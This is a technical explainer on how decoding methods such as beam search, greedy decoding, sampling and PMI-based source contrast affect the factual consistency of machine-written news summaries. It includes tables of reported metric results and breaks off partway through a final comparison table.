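# Self-verification during decoding and the factual consistency of machine-written summaries

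## Factual consistency and how a model writes a summary

Self-verification during decoding is a family of techniques that check machine-written text while a language model is still generating it, using signals from the model itself. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Given a news article, it can produce a short, fluent summary, but the summary may state things that the article does not. In automatic summarization, self-verification targets this fault. Some researchers address it by training the model differently, and others by correcting finished summaries. Decoding, the procedure that turns the model's predictions into text, comes between these two steps. Changing it requires no retraining. The obvious baseline for a new decoding procedure is beam search, which summarization systems have long used by default.

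### Consistency, truth and hallucination

A summary is factually consistent with its source document when the source supports every claim in it. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, put this in terms of entailment: anyone who accepts the source must also accept each statement in the summary. Many papers use the word "faithful" for the same property. Suppose that the source is this invented news item:

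> A climber from Leeds reached the summit of Mount Kilimanjaro on Sunday, eleven days after breaking her wrist in training. She raised £4,000 for a children's hospice.

A model might write any of these sentences about it:

- *A woman from Leeds climbed Kilimanjaro less than two weeks after breaking her wrist.* The source supports this, although the wording is new and the reader has to work out that eleven days are less than two weeks.
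- *The climber raised £40,000 for a children's hospice.* The source contradicts this.
- *A climber from Leeds has reached the top of Africa's highest mountain.* This is true, but nothing in the source says that Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain in Africa.

In summarization research, the last two sentences both contain a hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support, even if it is true. This usage follows *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which exempts paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. A hallucination is intrinsic when it misrepresents information from the source and extrinsic when it adds information from elsewhere. In the paper's example, an article covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary made an intrinsic error by calling his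 rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor. Another made an extrinsic error by renaming the candidate Nigel Goldsmith. A third correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, but this was still an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions the year.

A summary can also be consistent with its source but false. If the newspaper misprinted the sum as £4,000 and the climber really raised £5,000, a summary that says £4,000 is consistent with the article but wrong. For this reason, Kryściński and colleagues distinguish consistency checking, which tests a claim against one document, from fact-checking, which tests it against all available knowledge.

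Researchers disagree about whether a summary should be free to add true background. Maynez and colleagues think it should, if the addition makes the summary better. This freedom would have made little difference in their data, though. Annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles written by four neural models, and in 73 to 79% of the summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as a hallucination of the same type. Even for the best model, over 90% of the hallucinations were wrong. Later models have far more background knowledge, so true additions are probably more common now than in 2020.

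Outside summarization, "hallucination" means something else. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes has no real address because he is fictional. A summarization researcher could call that answer a hallucination, while a researcher in open-domain question answering could call it correct. Their proposed definition counts only claims that are false by a stated standard and labels unverifiable claims "unknown", so the sentence about Africa's highest mountain would not count as a hallucination. A reported 40% drop in hallucinations therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers checked the text against. An improvement on trivia questions, where answers are checked against facts about the world, may not carry over to summaries.

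### From probabilities to text

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let $x$ be the source document and $y$ a summary of $n$ tokens. The model assigns the whole summary a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the source and on the tokens already written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x)$$

Models of this kind are autoregressive, because each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next prediction. The probabilities themselves come from logits. A logit, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines it, is the raw, unnormalized score that the model's last layer gives to one token of the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one, which together form the output distribution:

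$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to one token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by $e^c$. A small bonus or penalty can therefore change which token is most probable, and many methods for steering a model during decoding amount to choosing the right adjustment.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens* that it can therefore miss a very probable word that follows a less probable one. In a two-token text, for example, the first token might be A, with probability 0.5, or B, with probability 0.4, while the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.1. The best second token has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although the best text that begins with B has a probability of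 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Beam search finds the second text by keeping several partial texts at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps both A and B after the first step, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the best two results. The text that begins with B now scores higher, so the search returns it. A beam of one is the same as greedy decoding. Programs usually add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, as in the version in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022). The ranking stays the same, with −1.02 for the text with B and −1.61 for the text with A.

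Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text, because it never returns to a prefix it has dropped. Trying every possible text is infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different texts of 20 tokens, while a beam of ten scores half a million extensions per step.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the nucleus, the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$. The method discards all other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $p$ = 0.9, the first nucleus in the example contains A and B, whose probabilities become 5/9 and 4/9. If the method draws B, the next nucleus contains only the token with probability 0.9, so that token is certain to follow.

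The cut is there because a vocabulary has a long tail of tokens whose small probabilities add up. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) works through a case in which each draw has a 3% chance of hitting an implausible token. Over 500 tokens, at least one hit is practically certain. By the same arithmetic, the chance is about even over 23 tokens, roughly the length of a one-sentence summary.

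The usual decoding method depends on the task. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search produces repetitive, generic text in open-ended writing, but they regarded it as the usual choice for tasks such as translation and summarization, where the input tightly limits the output. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. Wang and colleagues still recommend it where the length of the output is fairly predictable, and give summarization as an example. A chat assistant that summarizes a document on request is therefore probably not using beam search, even though much of the research on faithful decoding uses it as the baseline.

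### Why a probable summary can be inconsistent

These procedures use the source only through the model's probabilities, which estimate what a summary writer would say next rather than what the source supports. This gap comes partly from training. Maynez and colleagues point out that most summarization models learn to maximize the probability of human-written reference summaries word by word, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness. When the references contain details missing from the articles, as they often do in a widely used BBC dataset, the model learns to add such details.

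Models also tend to repeat phrases that were common in their training data. News stories that mention Kilimanjaro often call it Africa's highest mountain, so a model can give that phrase a high probability in a summary whether or not the source article contains it. Van der Poel and colleagues suspect that this happens mostly when a model is uncertain how to continue and defaults to text that was frequent in training. In *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) emphasize conflicts between the source and what the model has memorized. In their example, the input is about the 2024 Paris Olympics, but ordinary decoding still favours "Tokyo".

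A single token can make a summary unfaithful. In an example from *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the model gives "World" a higher probability than "British" at one step, but choosing "World" leads to an unfaithful sentence and choosing "British" leads to a faithful one. A more thorough search for probable text would not fix this, because the unfaithful sentence is the more probable one. Probability is still of some use as a guide to faithfulness, since Wan and colleagues also found beam search more faithful than random sampling on most measures. But when the more probable text is unfaithful, detecting the error requires a signal other than probability.

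### Datasets and measurements

Most experiments on faithful summarization use one or both of two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from BBC stories published between 2010 and 2017. They removed each story's one-sentence introduction, usually written by the journalist who wrote the story, and used it as the reference summary. CNN/DailyMail began as a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about news stories. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) turned it into a summarization dataset by joining each story's bullet-point highlights into a summary of several sentences.

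| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of article and summary | 226,711 | 311,672 |
| Average length of article | 431 words | 766 words |
| Average length of summary | 23 words | 53 words |
| Two-word sequences in the summary that are absent from the article | 83% | about 54% |

The last row matters most for consistency. A model can do well on CNN/DailyMail by copying, and a sentence copied whole from the source is nearly always consistent with it. XSum requires the model to rephrase and combine source material, which makes errors more likely. A decoding method's results may therefore differ considerably between the two datasets.

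The oldest way to score a summary is to measure its overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE counts shared single words (ROUGE-1), shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order (ROUGE-L). It ignores the source, so writing £40,000 for £4,000 counts as one mismatched word, the same as a harmless synonym. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces exact matches with similarity between embeddings, the vectors a neural network uses to represent words in context. Researchers normally use it to compare the summary with the reference too, but Wan and colleagues also use a variant, BS-Fact, that measures how closely the summary's tokens match the source.

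Measures of factual consistency compare the summary with the source, and *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) sorts them into two approaches, entailment and question answering. An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another. FactCC, a classifier built by Kryściński and colleagues, checks each summary sentence against the whole document. They trained it on sentences from news articles. Machine-translated paraphrases served as consistent examples, and they made inconsistent ones by swapping names, numbers or pronouns or by inserting a negation. SummaC instead scores pairs of sentences, one from the document and one from the summary, and combines the scores. DAE checks smaller units, the grammatical relations between words. AlignScore is a more general model, fine-tuned on data from many tasks to assess whether one text supports another.

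*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker with 770 million parameters that labels a claim as supported or unsupported by a document. Its synthetic training data include facts that can be established only by combining two sentences, an inference that earlier checkers often missed. The checker matched the accuracy of the much larger GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost. The lower cost matters a good deal if a decoder calls the checker many times for one summary.

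Question-answering measures assume that the source should give the same answers as the summary. One program generates questions from the summary, a second answers them from the source, and the score reflects how well the answers agree. For the sentence about £40,000, the question would be how much the climber raised, and the answer from the source would be a different figure. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary, to check whether the summary leaves out important content. QAFactEval uses the basic method with more carefully selected components.

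Fluency should be measured separately, because a decoder that forces faithful words into a sentence can make it less fluent. MAUVE scores how similar the distribution of a large set of machine-written texts is to that of a set of human-written ones, so it is of little use for judging a single summary.

All these programs approximate human judgement, some better than others. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness more closely than ROUGE did. Methods of human evaluation also vary. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark the unsupported words. Wan and colleagues asked three crowd workers to rate each summary from one star (a major factual error) to three (none), took the majority rating, and reported the share of summaries with three stars. They had other workers choose the most and least informative of five summaries, to guard against favouring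 a method that stays faithful by including very little information.

### Self-verification and other kinds of checking

Self-verification is a check that uses a signal from the model generating the text. This signal may be the model's token probabilities, its internal states, its answer to a prompt asking it to judge its own text, or the other summaries it produces for the same source. One example is *SED* (Self-Evaluation Decoding, 2024), which tests at each position whether the output distribution is uncertain. If it is, the algorithm selects a few candidate tokens, has the same model evaluate where each would lead, and takes the candidate with the best score. Otherwise, it decodes as usual.

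An external checker is a separate model or metric that scores whether the source supports the text. FactCC and MiniCheck can serve as external checkers during decoding, separately from their use in grading the results. Surveys of self-correction make the same distinction in different terms. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, use "self-feedback" and "external feedback", while *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) uses "intrinsic correction" and "external information".

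It matters whether a gain comes from self-verification or from an outside model, because a model may miss errors in its own text. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had language models verify solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Verification helped least when a model checked its own solutions, and most when the checker came from a different model family. Strong models were especially prone to accept their own wrong answers. The study did not test summarization, which differs from these tasks because the evidence is in the input, so the checker does not have to solve the problem again or rely on memory.

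Methods also differ in when they act. Pan and colleagues distinguish correction during generation from post-hoc correction, which revises a text after the model has finished it. Post-hoc correction would rewrite the sentence about £40,000 once the summary was complete. Reranking, which Pan and colleagues count as correction during generation, would have the model produce several complete summaries and reject the one with the wrong sum. A token-level check could stop the wrong figure before the rest of the summary builds on it, but it has to evaluate prefixes such as "The climber raised", which do not yet make a claim that can be compared with the source.

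## How standard beam search compares with greedy decoding and sampling

A check added to decoding is useful only if it improves on the decoder that would otherwise have written the summary. Beam search is a harder baseline than greedy decoding or random sampling because it usually produces more consistent summaries than either. It often beats greedy decoding by only a few points, but it can beat sampling by more than 40. A new method can therefore beat sampling by a wide margin and still do worse than ordinary beam search.

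### Results with BART and PEGASUS

In 2023, Wan and colleagues compared the three decoders on two versions of BART-large (406 million parameters), one fine-tuned on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail. They used a beam size of ten and nucleus sampling with $p$ = 0.9. Human raters also judged 200 summaries per decoder from each dataset. DAE is an error rate here, so lower is better.

| | Beam search | Greedy | Nucleus sampling |
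|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | |
| FactCC | 84.23 | 69.61 | 54.05 |
| DAE error rate | 3.30 | 8.15 | 21.61 |
| QuestEval | 60.03 | 59.13 | 56.43 |
| BS-Fact | 94.20 | 93.15 | 91.76 |
| Free of factual errors (human raters) | 98.0% | 92.5% | 81.5% |
| **XSum** | | | |
| FactCC | 22.97 | 23.53 | 21.04 |
| DAE error rate | 63.49 | 65.35 | 76.20 |
| QuestEval | 37.05 | 36.51 | 34.98 |
| BS-Fact | 89.45 | 89.28 | 88.62 |
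| Free of factual errors (human raters) | 43.5% | 45.0% | 32.0% |

Sampling came last on every measure. Beam search beat greedy decoding on every measure on CNN/DailyMail, but on XSum it led by less than two points on three of the automatic measures and fell slightly behind on FactCC. PEGASUS, a 568-million-parameter model built for summarization, showed the same pattern. Switching from greedy decoding to a beam of ten raised its FactCC score from 53.00 to 65.32 on CNN/DailyMail but lowered it from 24.53 to 22.75 on XSum.

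In the human ratings on XSum, greedy decoding did better than beam search, but only by three summaries out of 200, which could easily be chance. On CNN/DailyMail, beam search had 11 more error-free summaries than greedy decoding, and the raters found no major errors in its output, compared with 4% for greedy decoding. These differences are much less likely to be chance. The automatic scores can't show which method is more faithful on XSum, because none of the four metrics had a linear correlation above 0.20 with human judgements of XSum summaries. The evidence that beam search is more faithful than greedy decoding is therefore good for CNN/DailyMail and weak for XSum.

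Copying may explain part of the difference. CNN/DailyMail summaries reuse more of the article's wording, so searching for more probable text may also produce more copied text.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few beams. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's FactCC score rose from 69.61 with greedy decoding to 81.19 with a beam of four, but only to 84.23 with a beam of ten. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likewise advises that a beam width of two to five is usually enough.

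Sampling produces more factually consistent summaries as it becomes less random. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's FactCC score was 54.05 at $p$ = 0.9, 66.67 at $p$ = 0.5 and 69.58 at $p$ = 0.1, which is nearly the same as its score with greedy decoding. BART's sampling scores on XSum are less trustworthy because they hardly change between $p$ = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.9, although sampling at 0.1 should nearly match greedy decoding, as it does for PEGASUS. The $p$ setting may not have taken effect in those runs. PEGASUS still did worse with sampling on XSum, with a DAE error rate of 76.23 at $p$ = 0.9, against 68.33 for greedy decoding.

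### Results with newer models

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, compared decoders on a wider range of models before choosing which to use in preference training. They fine-tuned BART-large and GPT-J, a general 6-billion-parameter model, for summarization. They also tested the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, both without special training for the task. These two were only instructed to summarize the text in one sentence. Besides XSum, they used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with one-sentence summaries. The scores below are from AlignScore, and the sampling column averages two random samples per document.

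| | Beam search | Greedy | Sampling | Lead of beam over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSum** | | | | |
| BART | 61.9 | 58.9 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 66.9 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 80.5 | 59.9 | 2.0 |
| **TL;DR** | | | | |
| BART | 84.9 | 80.6 | 41.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 83.6 | 60.3 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 83.7 | 0.7 |
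| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 89.1 | 87.9 | 75.7 | 1.2 |

Beam search scored highest in all eight cases, but its lead varied widely. It beat greedy decoding by 9.2 points for GPT-J on XSum and by 0.7 points for LLaMA on TL;DR. The choice of model also mattered more than the choice between beam search and greedy decoding. On XSum, LLaMA with greedy decoding scored over 20 points higher than BART with beam search.

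Sampling did especially badly in this comparison, probably because the researchers drew from the whole vocabulary instead of excluding the least likely tokens, as nucleus sampling does. The choice of baseline therefore matters. On XSum, a method that improved LLaMA's sampled summaries by 15 points would bring them to about 82, still below plain greedy decoding.

These scores come from one automatic metric and are averages over many documents. Ye and colleagues warn that beam search doesn't always give the more consistent summary, and that greedy decoding can be more accurate when the two outputs are similar. They say earlier researchers mislabelled data by treating the beam-search summary as the better one in every training pair.

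### Better summaries that beam search discards

Beam search ends with several finished summaries and returns the most probable one. Wan and colleagues tested whether the others included anything more faithful. For a range of beam sizes, they compared the score of the returned summary with the highest score of any candidate in the beam, using each metric in turn. As the beam widened, the best available score rose much more than the score of the returned summary. These are the results for BART with a beam of ten:

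| | XSum, returned | XSum, best in beam | CNN/DailyMail, returned | CNN/DailyMail, best in beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 22.97 | 41.93 | 84.23 | 90.75 |
| DAE error rate | 63.49 | 50.82 | 3.30 | 1.92 |
| QuestEval | 37.05 | 41.17 | 60.03 | 63.26 |
| BS-Fact | 89.45 | 90.15 | 94.20 | 94.64 |

Widening the beam from one to ten reduced the DAE error rate on XSum by less than two points. Picking the candidate with the best DAE score from those ten would have reduced it by almost 13 more. Beam search therefore often finds a summary with a better DAE score but outputs a more probable one. A good enough verification step could recover the better-scoring summary without any retraining. Wan and colleagues went on to use external metrics to rerank finished candidates and to guide the search by lookahead.

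However, some of the apparent improvement is an artefact of scoring more candidates. Adding candidates can raise the best score but never lower it, even if the new ones are no more faithful than the rest. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unfaithful summaries and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of ten unfaithful candidates about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

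Scoring the chosen summaries with a different metric from the one used to select them gives a fairer test. When Wan and colleagues selected XSum candidates by FactCC, the FactCC score nearly doubled, but the DAE error rate barely moved, from 63.49 to 63.47. Selecting by BS-Fact worked better, cutting the DAE error rate to 56.33 and raising QuestEval slightly. So the beam probably contains more faithful summaries, but how many a method recovers depends heavily on the check it uses to select them.

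The candidates also tend to be very similar. For the four models that Ye and colleagues tested, the average similarity between the first and second candidates was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Their average AlignScores never differed by more than 1.4 points. A small difference in wording can still matter, as when one candidate gives £4,000 and the next gives £40,000. But if every candidate contains the same error, choosing among them can't remove it.

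Random samples often repeat the same text when the model is confident and vary more when it is uncertain. In short-form question answering, *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) found that a set of beam candidates covered more of the model's probability than the same number of random samples and contained fewer duplicates. It is less clear whether this also holds for summaries, which are longer and can be worded in far more ways.

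### Known faults of beam search

Beam search has a built-in bias towards short texts. Every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one, so a longer summary starts at a disadvantage. The usual remedy, which Ma, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, describe, is to divide the log probability by a power of the length. For a summary of $n$ generated tokens, the score is

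$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{n^{a}}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the formula favours longer texts. Take a summary of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and another of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. Their log probabilities are −6.93 and −10.22, so the short one wins when $a$ = 0. It still wins when $a$ = 0.5, by −2.19 to −2.28. When $a$ = 1, the long one wins, by −0.51 to −0.69. Systems often impose a minimum and a maximum length as well.

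None of these settings takes account of the source, yet they can affect consistency scores. A shorter summary usually contains fewer claims and so has fewer chances to be wrong. If a new decoder writes shorter summaries than the beam search it is compared with, some of its gain may come from length alone.

Beam search can also produce repetitive summaries. In an example from Ma and colleagues, BART used beam search to summarize an article about Barack Obama and climate change, and each of the three sentences after the first began with "Obama:" and a quotation. Penalizing repeated words made almost no difference to ROUGE scores on CNN/DailyMail. Ma and colleagues had more success with a small extra model that predicts how much total attention the summary should give each source token. Their decoder lowers a candidate's score when it exceeds that amount, which raised ROUGE-1 from 44.12 to 45.13.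 However, ROUGE measures overlap with reference summaries rather than consistency with the source.

Wang and colleagues describe diverse beam search, a variant that divides the beam into groups and rewards differences between them. This could help a reranker by giving it more varied candidates, though some would be less probable.

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes a more basic criticism, listing greedy decoding, beam search and low-temperature sampling among the causes of hallucination. It points out that probable text can be incorrect and that an early mistake can affect everything after it. Neither problem is a reason to prefer more random sampling, which uses the same probabilities and also builds on its own earlier tokens. In the summarization experiments above, extra randomness made consistency worse.

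### Instruction-tuned models and deployed systems

Training current chat models to follow instructions tends to make their output distributions more concentrated. If one token has a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding always selects it, sampling nearly always does, and beam search is unlikely to choose a different one. The choice of decoder should therefore matter less than it did for older models.

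In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2 7B with its chat version. On a news-writing task, the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, was 2.37 for the base model and 0.52 for the chat model. The differences between decoders were also smaller for the chat model on most tasks.

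A single decoder, DoLa, seems to be the reason Shi and colleagues report the two summarization datasets as exceptions. DoLa compares predictions from different layers of the model, and the chat model often failed to stop writing when using it. Without DoLa, the chat model's ROUGE-L scores on XSum range only from 15.77 to 16.96 across 13 decoders, while the base model's range from 20.23 to 27.88.

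Compared with greedy decoding, beam search lowered the base model's ROUGE-L score on XSum from 27.21 to 21.88 but raised the chat model's from 16.42 to 16.96. On CNN/DailyMail, it raised the chat model's score from 22.59 to 23.71. The study came closest to measuring consistency in a test of generated biographies, where 47.80% of the chat model's individual facts were correct with beam search, compared with 44.74% with greedy decoding and 44.78% with nucleus sampling. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, because the model wrote the biographies from memory.

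The results of Ye and colleagues are more direct, and suggest that instruction-tuned models still gain slightly from beam search. LLaMA and the distilled DeepSeek model gained 0.7 to 2.5 points over greedy decoding. *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling for Grammar-Constrained Text-to-SQL* (2026) also found an advantage for beam search, on a different task. When small language models turned questions into database queries, beam search was more accurate than a vote among samples at the same computing budget. A strict grammar limited what the models could write, so the result may not carry over to free text.

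Researchers who study summaries by current models don't always use beam search. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used greedy decoding by default, and its findings on summary quality changed little at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so low values favour the most probable tokens and high values make the choice more random.

Developers have a further reason to sample from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that low temperatures can cause repetitive loops in these models, and that providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. Ye and colleagues nevertheless got their most consistent summaries from the distilled DeepSeek model with beam search. Their task was short, and loops might be more likely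 in a long chain of reasoning.

People who run open models themselves can still choose beam search. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, includes it with a length penalty, and NVIDIA's *Sampling* documentation lists it as an option for the company's TensorRT-LLM software. Shi and colleagues found that beam search took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding, depending on the length of the text.

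Users of the leading commercial models have much less control over decoding. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if it sets the temperature, the nucleus threshold or a limit on the number of candidate tokens. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic tells developers to leave these settings out. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that allows only the default temperature of 1. That default suggests sampling rather than beam search, although these restrictions don't reveal exactly how the companies decode text.

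Access restrictions limit who can use verification during decoding. Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that supply the opening words of its answer. An outside developer would need such requests to delete a faulty passage and have the model continue from an earlier point. The developer can still request several complete summaries and choose among them, but only the provider can change how the model selects each token.

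## Comparing predictions with and without the source document

A developer who controls token selection can run the model twice at each step, once with the source document and once without, and compare the two predictions. A token that becomes much more probable when the document is present probably gets its score from the document, while one that is just as probable without it probably gets its score from the model's training. Source contrast adjusts the scores of candidate tokens according to this difference. When both predictions come from the model that writes the summary, source contrast is a form of self-verification, because it relies only on the model's own probabilities.

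### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely two things are to occur together than they would be if they were unrelated. For a source $x$ and a summary $y$,

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The second form follows because $p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$, so $p(x)$ cancels. Both remaining terms are sums over tokens, which lets a decoder score one token at a time:

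$$\text{PMI}_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

The first term is the usual beam-search score. The second penalizes tokens that the prefix alone makes likely. Suppose a summary of the climber's story begins "A woman from Leeds has climbed Kilimanjaro," and the model gives "Africa's" a probability of 0.40 and "eleven" a probability of 0.30. Ordinary decoding picks "Africa's" and continues with the unsupported phrase about the continent's highest mountain. Without the article, the probabilities might be 0.50 and 0.01. The PMI of "Africa's" is then log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22 and that of "eleven" is log(0.30/0.01) = 3.40, so decoding by PMI picks "eleven".

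PMI alone is a poor basis for choosing words, because it is a ratio of two probabilities and ignores how large they are. If the article raises an odd word's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the word's PMI is 6.9, twice that of "eleven", although the word is still very unlikely. Van der Poel and colleagues took the idea of using PMI from work on generic chatbot replies. They found that using it at every step lowered ROUGE-L by 3.13%.

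PMI also measures only how much the source raises a word's probability, which is weaker evidence than showing that the source supports the claim. In "She broke her wrist on Sunday", "Sunday" would score high because it appears in the article, even though Sunday was the day she reached the summit. Source contrast should therefore work better against extrinsic errors, which bring in outside material, than against intrinsic errors, which attach a detail from the source to the wrong event.

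### Entropy as a warning sign

To detect the uncertainty that they suspected of causing hallucinations, van der Poel and colleagues used the entropy of the output distribution, which grows as the probability spreads out:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x)$$

Their method, conditional PMI decoding (CPMI), applies the penalty only when entropy reaches a threshold $\tau$:

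$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x) - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}\{H_t \ge \tau\} \cdot \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When the summarizer is confident, CPMI is the same as ordinary beam search. A separate language model, trained on XSum articles and summaries, predicts the next token without the source. CPMI is therefore only partly self-verification, because the summarizer's own uncertainty triggers the penalty but the penalty itself comes from another model.

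The test of the link with hallucination used 500 XSum reference summaries in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. BART's average entropy was 3.115 at the first token of a hallucination and 2.390 at supported tokens. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to choosing among roughly 23 and 11 equally likely tokens. The standard errors were 0.051 and 0.013, so the gap is far too large to be chance. An older type of summarizer, trained only on XSum, showed a similar gap.

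Entropy is less useful for detecting hallucinations in practice. Many supported tokens also have high entropy, since there are often several good ways to continue a sentence. Entropy also drops quickly within a hallucination. In the same set of figures, the later tokens of a hallucination averaged 2.449, almost the same as supported tokens. Once a summary contains "Africa's", the model gives "highest mountain" a high probability, so a decoder that misses the first word is unlikely to catch the rest. The paper's appendix lists these figures under the older summarizer instead of BART, so one of the two labels must be wrong. The figures also come from summaries written by people, and the model's entropy may differ on its own text.

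In the comparison with beam search, both decoders used a beam of five:

| | Older model, beam search | Older model, CPMI | BART, beam search | BART, CPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| FACTScore | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| FactCC | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.227 |

FACTScore, which relies on a hallucination detector built for XSum, rose slightly for both models, and FactCC fell for both. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because FactCC's classifier was trained only on CNN/DailyMail. Their argument is reasonable, but BART's FACTScore gain was only 0.002. They had no human ratings, and they chose $\lambda$ and $\tau$ using 500 articles from the test set.

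One of the CPMI paper's own examples shows the method making a summary worse. The source article reports that a drunk driver killed a man on a motorbike. With beam search, the older model wrote that a driver had been jailed for causing the death of a man by careless driving. With CPMI, it described a driver "who crashed into a car which killed a couple".

BART's output may have changed so little because the threshold was too high. It was about 3.60, well above the average of 3.115 at the start of a hallucination, so the penalty probably never applied to many of the tokens it was meant for.

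### Comparing with the topic

A model that predicts without the article is a crude baseline because it may have no information about the summary's topic. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) keeps some information about the topic in this second prediction. The method takes three keywords from the article, adds the phrase "that is to say", and gives this prompt to both the summarizer and a small language model. It then penalizes words that are common for the topic, again only when entropy is high.

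In one example, an article quotes an economist who expects many Scottish businesses to have a successful 2017. CPMI produced a summary in which the Scottish Chambers of Commerce "issued a warning" about the economy. Warnings are common in economic news but not in text generally, so CPMI's penalty on the word was too small to prevent it. Using "economy", "businesses" and "GDP" as keywords increased the penalty on "warning", and the new summary correctly said that the economist expected a "successful" year.

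Chae and colleagues compared the methods with beam search on 11,333 XSum articles:

| | Beam search | CPMI | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, AlignScore | 60.02 | 60.09 | 60.78 |
| BART, FactCC | 21.43 | 21.53 | 21.82 |
| BART, ROUGE-L | 35.90 | 35.90 | 35.81 |
| PEGASUS, AlignScore | 59.28 | 59.31 | 59.40 |
| PEGASUS, FactCC | 22.02 | 21.91 | 22.09 |

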